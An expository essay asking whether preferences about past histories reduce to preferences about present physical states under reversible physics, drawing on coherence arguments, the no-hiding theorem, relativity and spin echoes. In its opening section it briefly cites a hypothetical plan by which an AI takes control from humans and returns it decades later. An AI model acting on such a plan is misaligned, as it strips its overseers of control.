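# Does the Complete Physical Present Contain the Past? How to Judge Whether a Preference About History Is a Preference About States

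## Preferences about states and preferences about histories

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, a preference is a ranking of possible outcomes. The theory leaves open whether an outcome is a state, meaning how the world (or a stated part of it) is at one time, or a history, meaning the whole sequence of states over a period. Someone who wants to own a house in ten years has a preference about a state. Someone who wants to get the house without cheating anybody seems to have a preference about a history, because they could end up owning the same house whether or not they cheated.

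Some well-known arguments about rational agents work if outcomes are states but not if they are histories. One objection from physics is that this distinction is not real. If the laws of nature are reversible, so that each complete state of the world has exactly one possible predecessor, then today's state may already determine everything that happened before it, and a preference about the past would really be a preference about the present.

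### States, histories and utility functions

Write a history as $h = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $T$ is the end of the period. (Chopping time into steps is a convenience.) A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A utility function over histories, $U(h)$, can depend on anything that happens along the way. A state preference is the special case in which some function $v$ of the state at one given time does all the work:

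$$U(h) = v(s_T) \text{ for every history } h.$$

Two histories that end in the same state must then get the same number, even if they took different routes to it. Every state preference is therefore trivially a history preference. It is much less obvious whether every history preference is also a state preference.

Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), a post about AI systems that let people switch them off, distinguishes preferences about future states from other kinds by how an agent decides. An agent with preferences about future states chooses between courses of action by comparing how the world will be after the action is over, typically long after. Other kinds of preference let the agent also care about what happens during the action. One of his examples contrasts "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" with "the humans will remain in control". A plan that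 takes control from people now and returns it decades later satisfies the first preference but not the second.

The numbers themselves mean little, since multiplying every utility by 9.2 would not change the agent's behaviour. They start to matter when the agent faces lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) if its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. It can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Sufficiently small changes in the probabilities do not overturn a strict preference (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking (independence). The user of the theorem has to specify whether the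 outcomes are states or histories, because the four conditions do not.

### Why going in circles looks like a mistake

A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function is harming itself by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a simple example with pizza. A diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free switch to onion, and another free switch back to mushroom. He now has the slice he began with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because the diner could have done strictly better by keeping the original slice and the penny.

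His second example does not assume circular preferences. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all three trades. As long as she values apples, we can conclude that she did badly without knowing what the rate should be.

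Alice did badly if she cares about the fruit she ends up holding. But if she goes to the market because she enjoys haggling, an afternoon of it may be worth 3 apples to her. Byrnes similarly imagines a pizza customer who has no interest in toppings and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. For that customer, the pennies buy cheap entertainment. A customer who cared about toppings could make the same purchases, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they bought.

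People dispute how much mathematics supports coherence arguments in general. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* says only that one "might be able to prove" the hoped-for result that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects that people writing about AI safety often cite theorems to this effect, and that no such theorems exist. The objection doesn't affect the pizza and fruit examples, which anyone can check by hand, but those examples already specify the domain of the preferences.

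### The traveller

The best example of this is about travel. Yudkowsky credits Steve Omohundro with remarking that a person with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) adds prices to the example, with a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco.

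Suppose that only places matter, and that each leg shows the traveller preferring the next city to the present one. Write $F$, $J$ and $B$ for being in each city. The three purchases then require

$$u(J) > u(F), \qquad u(B) > u(J), \qquad u(F) > u(B),$$

and no three numbers satisfy all of these. The traveller has spent $150 to stand where he stood in the morning, and could do the same again tomorrow until the money ran out.

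If the outcomes are histories instead, the traveller compares a day at home with a day spent going round the bay, and values the second more, by enough to cover the fares. That preference is a single inequality, so it involves no contradiction. Plenty of people pay to ride a scenic railway that brings them back to the station they left from, and nobody thinks their preferences are irrational.

So the verdict on the traveller turns on the domain of the utility function, and his behaviour does not reveal the domain. Rohin Shah made this into a general reply to Yudkowsky in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent at all and write down its policy, the rule that gives its action after each possible history. Then define

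$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent collects 1 at every step, and any agent that departs from the policy even once collects less. So the agent maximises $U$ perfectly, whatever it does. Shah's examples are a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximises a utility function over histories, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them.

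Shah explains why this does not refute von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of their conditions concern lotteries, and his construction has none. An observer sees one history happen and others not happen. Without chance, the conditions reduce to little more than transitivity, and ranking whatever the agent did above whatever it did not do is always transitive.

Yudkowsky expected that strong optimisation would remove any incoherence simple enough for people to predict, so that a very capable AI system would look to them like an expected utility maximiser. Shah replies that this may well be true but rules out no behaviour, because the twitching robot also qualifies. He grants that nobody would set out to build a superintelligent robot that only twitches, but he says this is a fact about the people who build AI systems and cannot be derived from coherence arguments. He seems clearly right on the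 narrow logical question. Yudkowsky's argument is quite strong when the agent cares about what it ends up with, but it gives no reason why an agent must care only about that.

### Two definitions of coherence

Ngo entered the disagreement looking for a version of Yudkowsky's claim precise enough to test. He noticed that the standard theory describes preferences between hypothetical lotteries at one moment, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what observers see an agent do over time. Connecting them requires a new definition, and Ngo proposes two.

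Under the first, outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the universe at an instant. An agent is coherent if its choices fit some consistent set of preferences over lotteries on those states and also fit fixed values attached to the states, in the following way. Each state $s$ has a value $r(s)$ of its own, and its total worth is that value plus the expected worth of the best course of action from there:

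$$V(s) = r(s) + \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$. (This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems in which choices follow one another.) The coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected worth. The past matters to it only as evidence about the present and the future. The traveller fails this test so long as he also had the option of staying put: one of the three cities has a value at least as high as the others, and by remaining there he would collect that value at every step and save the fares.

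Under the second definition, outcomes are world-trajectories (called histories here), which are complete ways for the universe to play out from beginning to end. Only one of them happens, and the agent's later choices can depend on earlier events in any way. The traveller meets this definition, and by Shah's construction every other agent does too.

Ngo has doubts about both definitions. The second doesn't rule out any behaviour, and the first excludes goals that seem reasonable, such as wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. He argues that the state of the world in any single year doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may have been lost or falsified. He takes a similar case from Shah, in which a musician wants to play a great song all the way through and would not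 be content to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo also thinks that people who live by moral rules or virtues care about histories more than states, and that almost everybody does so some of the time.

He later added a note at the top of the post saying that he was "no longer confident" that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument. One weakness is visible in the post itself. The traveller never gets back to $F$. He returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of San Jose and Berkeley, a state we can call $F'$. Since $F'$ differs from $F$, he has not gone in a circle, and the three inequalities no longer contradict one another. If states include every detail, no agent ever faces the same choice twice, and no agent counts as incoherent under the first definition either. People ordinarily ignore such details.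 A man who turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems to have changed his mind for no reason, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But no coherence argument requires an agent to ignore these details.

### The challenge from reversible physics

The sunburn and the memories also suggest a way to turn the traveller's taste for round trips into a preference about states. We can say that he wants to be in $F'$, the state of being in San Francisco with the traces of a day's travel on him. This works to the extent that the traces show he travelled, but a man who spent the day under a sun lamp and had the memories planted would also be in $F'$, so it is not quite the same preference. A fuller description of the state would distinguish the two men, and a complete description might distinguish every pair of different pasts.

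Ngo raises this challenge against himself in a footnote to the example of the thousand-year book. Quantum mechanics has a property called unitarity: as long as the standard equation of motion holds, different full quantum states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. The laws of physics therefore seem to be reversible, and the current state of the universe ("or multiverse, rather") contains all the information needed in theory to deduce whether any earlier goal was met. If so, the present contains enough information to determine whether somebody read the book in each of the thousand years, even after the last copy has rotted and the last reader has died. Ngo calls this a technicality and sets it aside, saying that he was talking about large-scale features of the world and that, if the challenge held, preferences about states would have all the problems of preferences about histories.

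The challenge is easier to examine in a case with a fixed deadline. Suppose an agent prefers never to tell a lie before 1 January 2050, where a lie is an assertion that the agent believes to be false. Let $T$ be midnight at the start of that day. The agent's utility function assigns 1 to every history up to $T$ in which it tells no lie and 0 to every other. The example is adapted from Byrnes's reply to a commenter on his post, which concerned an agent that prefers to be telling the truth right now. Byrnes remarked that, because the laws of physics are time-reversible, a ranking of histories up to $T$ is equivalent to a ranking of states at $T$.

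Suppose that in 2031 the agent falsely tells a neighbour that it enjoyed her party. Nobody else hears. The neighbour forgets the remark within a week and dies in 2040, and the agent forgets it too. In a second history, the agent says something tactful and true instead, and everything afterwards goes the same way as far as anyone could ever notice. The two worlds look alike to an observer at midnight, so a preference based on how the world looks cannot rank one above the other. According to the challenge, the worlds still differ, because the two remarks made different sounds, the sounds warmed the walls in slightly different patterns, and the difference persists in the exact arrangement of the particles at $T$. A ranking of exact arrangements could then give 1 to the honest world and 0 to the other without mentioning 2031.

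Judging the challenge takes five steps. The first is to specify whether the present includes a room, a planet or the complete physical state of everything (a microstate). The second is to check that a present of that extent has only one possible past. If it does, the third step is to rewrite the preference of the agent that will not lie as a preference about states and examine the result. The fourth is to set aside the complete description, which no agent inside the world has, and ask how much of the past the agent can still recover from records, its own memory and features coarse enough for it to distinguish. The fifth is to compare how agents with the original and rewritten preferences would act, including whether either would gain by forging a record.

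## Deciding what the complete present includes

You can't tell from a photograph of a ball two metres above the ground whether somebody threw it up or dropped it from a window. In Newton's mechanics, a ball's position at one moment is consistent with any number of pasts, and you need its velocity as well to determine which one happened. The same is true of the air around the agent when, in 2031, the agent falsely tells its neighbour that it enjoyed her party. The position of every molecule in the universe at midnight on 1 January 2050 would not be enough to determine which remark the agent made.

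Velocity is arguably already a piece of history, since it is the rate at which position changes, and a rate seems to need more than one moment. This objection has some force against Newtonian states, but less in quantum mechanics, where the description at a single instant contains whatever plays the role of velocity. The quantum state of a particle is a complex-valued wave $\psi(x)$, and $|\psi(x)|^2$ gives the probability of finding the particle near $x$. Multiplying the wave by $e^{ikx}$ changes none of these probabilities but adds $\hbar k$ to the particle's momentum. So two particles can have the same position probabilities now but different momenta, and therefore different pasts.

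A catalogue of the quantum state of each particle would also be incomplete. Take two qubits (a qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$) and compare these joint states:

$$|\Phi^+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle + |11\rangle\big), \qquad |\Phi^-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle - |11\rangle\big).$$

Measuring only one qubit can't distinguish the two states, because each qubit on its own looks completely random in both, but a measurement on the pair can distinguish them with certainty. The microstate therefore has to be the joint state of everything, including the correlations.

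### How far the traces of a remark travel

Suppose the remark takes two seconds. Ordinary speech carries very roughly ten microwatts of sound, so the agent puts about twenty microjoules into the room. The walls, the furniture and the neighbour's coat absorb the sound within a second or so and become very slightly warmer. Warm surfaces radiate infrared light, and twenty microjoules is the energy of something like a quadrillion infrared photons. The air absorbs much of the infrared that leaves a house, but on a clear night some escapes into space at wavelengths the atmosphere barely absorbs.

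By the deadline, light that left Earth in the middle of 2031 is about 18.5 light-years away. If the agent has been running since the start of 2026, the oldest light that could carry evidence about its honesty is 24 light-years away, and nothing sent later can catch up with it. The other traces are on Earth or somewhere between Earth and that light, because the house keeps radiating for as long as it stands.

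The escaped light matters because it can be the only remaining trace of a past event. When an excited atom emits a photon and drops to its lowest state, it becomes exactly like an atom of the same kind that was in that state all along. Only the photon then distinguishes their pasts. Someone who examined the atoms and ignored the photon could not tell which atom had emitted it, however good the instruments. The same problem arises constantly for a room and for a brain, or whatever hardware the agent runs on. It also arises for Earth, which radiates away about as much energy as it receives from the Sun.

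### The no-hiding theorem

Once the sound of an untruthful remark has died away, the room may look the same as it would have after a truthful one. The difference might then be in the surroundings, or only in how the room and the surroundings correlate.

Ordinary information can be recoverable from two parts together but from neither part alone. To encrypt one bit $m$ with a one-time pad, the sender picks a random key bit $k$ and transmits $c = m \oplus k$, which flips the message bit if $k$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if $k$ is 0. Both $k$ and $c$ are random, and having only one of them reveals nothing about $m$, but anyone who has both can work it out.

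Braunstein and Pati (2007), in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*, proved that an arbitrary quantum state cannot disappear in this way between two parts of a closed system. They were interested in black holes, but the proof is general. Call the part that loses the information $O$ and everything else $A$. Suppose that $O$ ends up in the same state $\sigma$ whatever state $|\psi\rangle$ went in. One can then write the final state of the whole as

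$$|\psi\rangle \;\to\; \sum_k \sqrt{p_k}\; |k\rangle_O \otimes |A_k(\psi)\rangle_A .$$

The numbers $p_k$ and the states $|k\rangle$ come from $\sigma$, so only the environment states $|A_k(\psi)\rangle$ can vary with the input. For any given input, these environment states are orthogonal, so some measurement could distinguish them perfectly.

The next step uses linearity, the rule that a superposition of inputs produces the same superposition of outputs. Feed in $\alpha|\psi\rangle + \beta|\psi_\perp\rangle$, where $|\psi_\perp\rangle$ is orthogonal to $|\psi\rangle$. The environment states superpose in the same proportions, and they must still be orthogonal to one another. Write $X$ for the inner product of $|A_l(\psi)\rangle$ with $|A_k(\psi_\perp)\rangle$, and $Y$ for the inner product of $|A_l(\psi_\perp)\rangle$ with $|A_k(\psi)\rangle$. Orthogonality then requires

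$$\alpha^*\beta X + \alpha\beta^* Y = 0$$

for all complex $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is possible only if $X$ and $Y$ are both zero. Every combination of a $k$ and a basic input state therefore has its own slot in the environment, orthogonal to all the others. A reversible operation on the environment alone can rearrange the slots so that the final state becomes

$$\sum_k \sqrt{p_k}\; |k\rangle_O \otimes \big(|q_k\rangle \otimes |\psi\rangle\big)_A .$$

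The original $|\psi\rangle$ is now in the environment as a separate factor. *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) explains that an agent with access only to the environment could in principle recover it completely.

Real rooms never lose information perfectly, so it matters that the result still holds when the loss is slightly imperfect. Braunstein and Pati show that if $O$ conceals the input to within an error $\epsilon$, the final state overlaps with a perfect case by at least $1 - \epsilon/2$.

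"Environment" here means everything else. With three parts instead of two, a quantum state can vanish from each part separately. Braunstein and Pati's example is teleportation, which transfers a quantum state using a shared entangled pair and a message. If the whole procedure is treated as quantum, then at one stage the sender's equipment, the message and the receiver's qubit each look random, although any two of them together still contain the state. By analogy, the house, the rest of Earth and the escaped light might each contain nothing about a quantum state that two of them jointly preserve. Braunstein and Pati make a similar point about systems that settle into thermal equilibrium, where the missing information may lie in correlations between nearby and distant parts of the environment.

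The theorem is of limited help with lies because it concerns arbitrary quantum states, whereas the preference depends on a yes-or-no fact. Zhu (2020), in *Hiding and masking quantum information in complex and real quantum mechanics*, notes that correlations between two quantum systems can completely conceal classical information. The states $|\Phi^+\rangle$ and $|\Phi^-\rangle$ are an example. Suppose that one qubit stands for Earth and the other for everything that has left it, and that honesty leads to $|\Phi^+\rangle$ and lying to $|\Phi^-\rangle$. Then neither Earth nor what has left it contains any evidence of the lie on its own, but the two together show whether it was told.

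This does not contradict the theorem, because the same process fails to conceal superpositions. If the input is $\alpha$ times the honest case plus $\beta$ times the lie, the probability of finding 0 in either qubit is $|\alpha+\beta|^2/2$. This is one half for the honest case alone or the lie alone, but 1 when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. Zhu shows that correlations can conceal even superpositions if the coefficients are real numbers, though the required size of the combined system grows exponentially with the dimension of the original.

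So the theorem does not justify looking for information about the lie in the surroundings alone. The reversibility of the whole preserves that information, and Braunstein and Pati assume this reversibility rather than prove it.

### A test with three nuclei

Samal, Pati and Kumar (2010), in *Experimental Test of Quantum No-Hiding Theorem*, reported what they believed was the first laboratory test of the theorem. They dissolved dibromofluoromethane in acetone and used nuclear magnetic resonance, which manipulates and reads the spins of atomic nuclei with radio pulses and magnetic fields. In each molecule, the hydrogen nucleus was the system that would lose its information, and the fluorine and carbon nuclei were its entire environment.

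They pointed the hydrogen spin in a chosen direction, described by two angles, and put the other two spins into an equal superposition of their four joint states. A sequence of pulses then acted on the hydrogen in a way that depended on the other two. For one joint state it left the hydrogen alone, and for each of the other three it rotated the hydrogen half a turn about a different axis. In theory the result for the hydrogen by itself is

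$$\frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3} \sigma_k\,|\psi\rangle\langle\psi|\,\sigma_k = \frac{I}{2},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the four operations and $I/2$ is a completely random spin. The original direction has dropped out of the right-hand side. The experimenters then applied three further operations to the fluorine and carbon only, after which the carbon spin should have pointed in the direction that the hydrogen had at the start.

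The results matched the predictions to within a few per cent. The team tried 325 starting directions in steps of 15 degrees, and the carbon signal rose and fell with the angles as predicted. They also reconstructed the full final state for some directions, and its entries differed from the theoretical ones by about 2% on average and 5% at most. The hydrogen and fluorine should have ended in the state $|\Phi^+\rangle$ whatever the starting direction, and the deviations for that pair were about 5% on average and 7% at most. Outside interference was probably a minor source of error, because a run took about 30 milliseconds and the spins' shortest coherence time was 700 milliseconds.

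Samal and colleagues call this a proof of principle, which seems right. They designed the scrambling, so they knew how to undo it, and they controlled every part of an environment that consisted of two nuclei. Neither condition holds in the neighbour's kitchen, where nobody designed the scrambling and the environment includes light that left the solar system years ago. The experiment is good evidence that quantum mechanics describes small isolated systems correctly. We assume that the same laws hold at the scale of a kitchen, but even if they do, nobody could carry out the recovery there.

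### Which slice counts as now

"The state of the universe at $T$" is ambiguous, even when $T$ is a precise time such as midnight on 1 January 2050. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and none of them is more correct than the others. At low speeds, the disagreement about an event at distance $x$ is about $vx/c^2$, where $v$ is their relative speed along the line to the event and $c$ is the speed of light. For someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour past a person standing still, the disagreement about an event 24 light-years away is about three and a half seconds. At Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres a second, it is roughly 21 hours for the same distance.

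Physicists deal with this by choosing a slice through spacetime. A slice is spacelike if nothing, not even light, could get from one point on it to another. It is a Cauchy surface if every possible path of something moving slower than light, extended as far as possible into the past and the future, crosses it exactly once, so nothing can get from the past to the future without passing through the slice.

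Many Cauchy surfaces pass through the agent at midnight and diverge further out. If the laws are reversible, the complete state on any one of them determines the complete state on all the others, so the choice of surface doesn't affect whether the present fixes the past. It does affect how the state preference has to be written, because the particles are arranged differently on different surfaces, and a function that picks out the honest arrangements on one surface would give the wrong answers on another.

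For a preference that covers a limited time span, part of a slice is enough. For example, anything that left Earth after the start of 2026 is still within 24 light-years of Earth at $T$, so under reversible laws the complete state of a ball of that radius around Earth at $T$ fixes what happened on Earth from then on. The ball is much smaller than the universe, but it contains the agent and more than a hundred stars, which is far more than an agent could inspect.

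Some spacetimes have no Cauchy surface. Those that have one are called globally hyperbolic, and physicists often assume that ours is one of them. The assumption fails if travellers can return to their own past, since they could then cross the same slice repeatedly. It also fails in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe in which signals can arrive from infinitely far away within a finite time. Inside a rotating or electrically charged black hole, Einstein's equations allow an inner horizon, beyond which data on an earlier slice no longer determine what happens, though some physicists doubt that such horizons form. These cases matter for claims about the whole past of the universe but much less for the party remark, because astronomers know of no black hole within 24 light-years.

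### Does relativity count against states?

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, and Richard Ngo argued about this in an online discussion of coherence arguments. Demski said that relativity shows the simple notion of a state is not quite right. Ngo thought this mixed up two levels of description. He said that if agents think in terms of states, a model of their goals should use states, whether or not these correspond to anything in fundamental physics.

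Demski answered that states are a way of organising a model of the world, so physics can show that they are a poor one. He said that designers who build agents around a sequence of states have assumed a single line of time without noticing, and that rational agents can take more general forms. He also doubted that capable agents would all come to think in states, because states do not reflect the world perfectly. Ngo disagreed most strongly with this last point. He argued that agents will mostly face problems unrelated to relativity, and that their habits of thought will suit those problems. He added that people can reason about relativity without having relativistic intuitions.

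Demski admitted that the objection was pedantic in most contexts. He would press it only if somebody used a state-based model as a central assumption in proving something significant about rational agents. The claim that every history preference is really a state preference comes close to that, so the objection is worth raising here. But a Cauchy surface answers it as far as the physics goes, if one exists and somebody specifies it. Ngo is probably right about how agents will think, but that doesn't help define the complete present.

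Demski also suggested avoiding slices by adding up value over small regions of spacetime. An agent that hates lying could penalize each region in which it lies, without having to say which distant events are simultaneous with the lie. Relativity therefore causes more trouble for the rewritten preference than for the original one. A third participant thought that realistic agents have a bigger problem than relativity, because they can't represent detailed states of the world at all.

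### A checklist

Anyone who claims that the present contains the past should be able to do the following:

1. Describe the present with velocities and fields as well as positions or, in quantum mechanics, with the joint state of all the parts.
2. Give the period that the preference covers, and include everything that light could have reached since the period began.
3. Specify the slice, and check that the relevant part of spacetime has one that fixes the past.
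4. Keep to the same present for the rest of the argument.

People most often go wrong on the last item, by proving the claim for the universe and then applying it to the agent's surroundings. The equivalence that Byrnes noted can hold for a ball 24 light-years in radius even if the neighbour's house, the agent's memory and the whole of Earth in 2050 would be the same whatever the agent had said about the party.

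## Checking that the present has only one possible past

The present contains the past only if the laws of physics are reversible. Neither determinism nor having laws that work equally well in both directions of time is enough to establish this, though people sometimes cite these properties in its defense.

Let $F$ be the rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. Laws are deterministic towards the future if every state has exactly one successor, $F(s)$. They are reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor. They are symmetric under time reversal if a film of any permitted process, shown backwards, is also a film of a permitted process. Showing a film of moving balls backwards reverses their velocities, so write $R$ for the operation that does this. For laws that have an inverse, symmetry then means

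$$F^{-1} = R\,F\,R.$$

You can take the world one step into its past by reversing the velocities, applying the ordinary laws and reversing the velocities again.

John Conway's Game of Life is deterministic but not reversible. It runs on an unlimited grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. An empty grid stays empty. A grid with one live cell also becomes empty, because that cell has no live neighbours and every cell around it has only one. Someone who wanted the grid never to have contained a live cell could not express this as a ranking of final states, because even a complete description of the empty grid would fit both histories.

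Reversibility doesn't require determinism either. In a world where a coin lands at random every second and each result appears on a wall that nothing can erase, the wall today is compatible with many futures but only one past.

Whether laws are symmetric in time is also a separate question from whether each state has only one possible past. A particle that steps left or right at random follows statistical laws that look the same in both directions of time, but its present position does not reveal its last step. A clock hand that only turns clockwise has one predecessor for every position, but a film of it played backwards shows a forbidden motion. Nature is a little like the clock hand. Physicists have found that certain processes involving the weak nuclear force happen at different rates from their time-reversed versions, but the standard theory of these processes is still unitary, so this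 asymmetry does not give any state a second past.

### A grid that can run backwards

Edward Fredkin invented a way to make a grid of cells reversible. The next row depends on the current row and also on the row before it:

$$c_i^{\,t+1} = f(\text{neighbours of } i \text{ at } t) \oplus c_i^{\,t-1},$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. As a simple example, let $f$ be the left neighbour $\oplus$ the right neighbour. Start with an empty row followed by a row with a single 1, with every cell outside the table at 0.

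| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |

Applying $f$ to step 2 gives 0100010, and combining this with step 1 gives step 3. Suppose somebody has only steps 3 and 4. Applying $f$ to step 3 gives 1000001, and combining this with step 4 gives 0010100, which is step 2. The same procedure on steps 2 and 3 gives 0001000, which is step 1, and on steps 1 and 2 it gives the empty row at the start.

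This works for any $f$, including the rule of the Game of Life, because combining a row with the same thing twice gives back the original row. It works only if the state includes both rows. A row of all 1s and a row of all 0s both make $f$ equal to 0 everywhere, so if the row before is the same in both cases, the row after is too. Someone with only the latest row could not tell which of the two pasts produced it. The earlier row plays the same part as the velocity of the ball in the photograph.

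### What classical and quantum mechanics guarantee

Classical mechanics describes a system by its positions $q$ and momenta $p$, which together locate it at a point in phase space. A function $H$, usually the energy, determines how the point moves:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

If the forces vary smoothly enough, exactly one solution passes through each point, both forwards and backwards in time, so each state has a single past.

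Textbooks often credit Liouville's theorem instead, but it concerns something slightly different. Take a region of phase space that contains many possible states and follow all of them. The rate at which the region expands is

$$\frac{\partial \dot q}{\partial q} + \frac{\partial \dot p}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial q\,\partial p} - \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial p\,\partial q} = 0,$$

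so its volume never changes. A puck with drag shows that this is a separate matter from reversibility. Its velocity falls as $v_0e^{-\gamma t}$, so any region of possible states shrinks, but two pucks with different starting velocities never reach exactly the same one. Liouville's theorem rules out this kind of shrinking. It still allows a region to become extremely thin in one direction while it stretches in another, which happens in chaotic systems and makes their pasts so hard to compute.

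The smoothness condition matters because without it Newtonian mechanics permits states with many pasts. Del Santo and Gisin (2022), in *The open past in an indeterministic physics*, mention an exception called Norton's dome, a hill whose shape gives a frictionless ball the equation $\ddot r = \sqrt r$, where $r$ is the distance from the top. If somebody sends the ball up with exactly the right speed, it follows $r = (t_0 - t)^4/144$, arrives at the top at time $t_0$ and stays there. Its state is then the same whenever it arrived and whichever side it came from, and the same as if it had always been there. But this dome has infinite curvature at its top, and nobody could build one out of atoms.

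In quantum mechanics, the corresponding guarantee is unitarity. If $U$ is the operation that moves the state forward in time, then $U^\dagger U = I$, and for any two states

$$\langle U\phi\,|\,U\psi\rangle = \langle\phi|U^\dagger U|\psi\rangle = \langle\phi|\psi\rangle.$$

Two states are physically the same only if the size of this overlap is 1. The overlap never changes, so different states can't merge. They can't drift further apart either, so exact quantum states lack the sensitivity to initial conditions that defines classical chaos. If the honest and dishonest versions of 2031 differ as complete quantum states, they differ by exactly as much at midnight on 1 January 2050.

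### Collapse, branches and black holes

Textbook quantum mechanics has a second rule, under which a measurement turns a superposition into one of its components at random. Spontaneous collapse theories replace this rule with a physical process that happens everywhere. Del Santo and Gisin (2019) point out in *Physics without Determinism* that these theories add non-unitary terms to the standard equation and make different predictions from it, so experiments can test them. In the best-known version, each particle's wave suddenly concentrates around a random place about once every 300 million years, so in an object with $10^{23}$ particles this happens about ten million times a second.

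Suppose a collapse turns a qubit in the state $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$ into $|0\rangle$. The final state is compatible with every value of $\alpha$ except zero, so it does not fix the past. (The actual theory multiplies the wave by a bell curve, which somebody could undo if they knew the time and place of every collapse, but the final state does not record them.) In such a world, the complete present would give only a probability that the agent lied. Experimenters have found no sign of spontaneous collapse, but they haven't ruled out every version of the theory.

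Gisin (2024), in *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths*, argues that quantum experiments show nature continually producing new information, and that this supports indeterminism. Even if he is right, the present has more than one possible past only if old information disappears. The coins in the earlier example also produce new information every second, but the wall preserves all of it, so only one past is consistent with the present.

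The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. When an observer measures the qubit, the result is

$$\alpha\,|0\rangle|\text{saw } 0\rangle + \beta\,|1\rangle|\text{saw } 1\rangle,$$

and both terms, or branches, are equally real. Running the whole state backwards recovers $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$ and an observer who has not yet looked. Running only the first branch backwards gives an observer who has not yet looked and a qubit in the state $|0\rangle$, which is a past that never happened. So it matters that *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* puts the information about the past in the state of the multiverse.

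But even if the multiverse has only one possible past, that doesn't settle whether the agent lied at the party. If quantum events in the agent's hardware affected what it told its neighbour, then the complete state in 2050 contains branches that descend from the lie and branches that descend from the tactful truth. This state has one past, in which the agent did both. Anyone who asks whether the agent lied has to specify a branch, and unitarity does not guarantee that a single branch has only one possible past. In practice, branches that have separated almost never rejoin, so the traces within a branch may well be enough to determine whether the agent lied there, but that is a claim about records and needs its own evidence.

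Black holes are the exception that worries physicists most. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that they slowly radiate away, and that the radiation depends only on the hole's mass, charge and spin. If one hole formed from encyclopaedias and another from gravel, and they matched in all three, both would end as the same random radiation, so that final state would have two possible pasts.

As of 2026 the question remains open. Most specialists expect the information to survive, but a minority of physicists still argue that evaporation destroys it. Since 2019 several groups have calculated that the entropy of the radiation rises and later falls during evaporation, as unitarity requires. These calculations use simplified models of gravity and don't show how anyone could read the information in the radiation. The dispute has little bearing on the party remark, because a black hole with the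 mass of the Sun would take roughly $10^{67}$ years to evaporate. Anything that fell in after 2031 would still be inside at midnight, and a slice that passes through the interior would include it.

### Running a system backwards in the laboratory

In the nineteenth century Josef Loschmidt objected to the claim that mechanics explains why gases settle into equilibrium. He argued that reversing the velocity of every molecule would return the gas to its earlier arrangement. Nobody can do this to a gas, but the physicist Erwin Hahn found a way to do something similar with the spins of atomic nuclei.

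In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) placed liquids such as glycerine in a strong magnetic field, where the nuclear spins of hydrogen turn about the field roughly 30 million times a second. A short radio pulse tipped the spins so that they turned in step and produced a signal in a coil. The field was slightly uneven, so some spins turned faster than others, and the signal faded as they fell out of step. Hahn then applied a second pulse, about half a millisecond after the first in one of his published traces. The signal stayed at zero, then reappeared without a further pulse when the same interval had passed again.

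The simplest version of the trick uses a second pulse that flips the spins over. A spin that turns faster than average by $\Delta\omega$ is ahead by an angle $\Delta\omega\,\tau$ after a time $\tau$. The flip puts it behind by the same angle, and it catches up after another $\tau$:

$$-\Delta\omega\,\tau + \Delta\omega\,\tau = 0.$$

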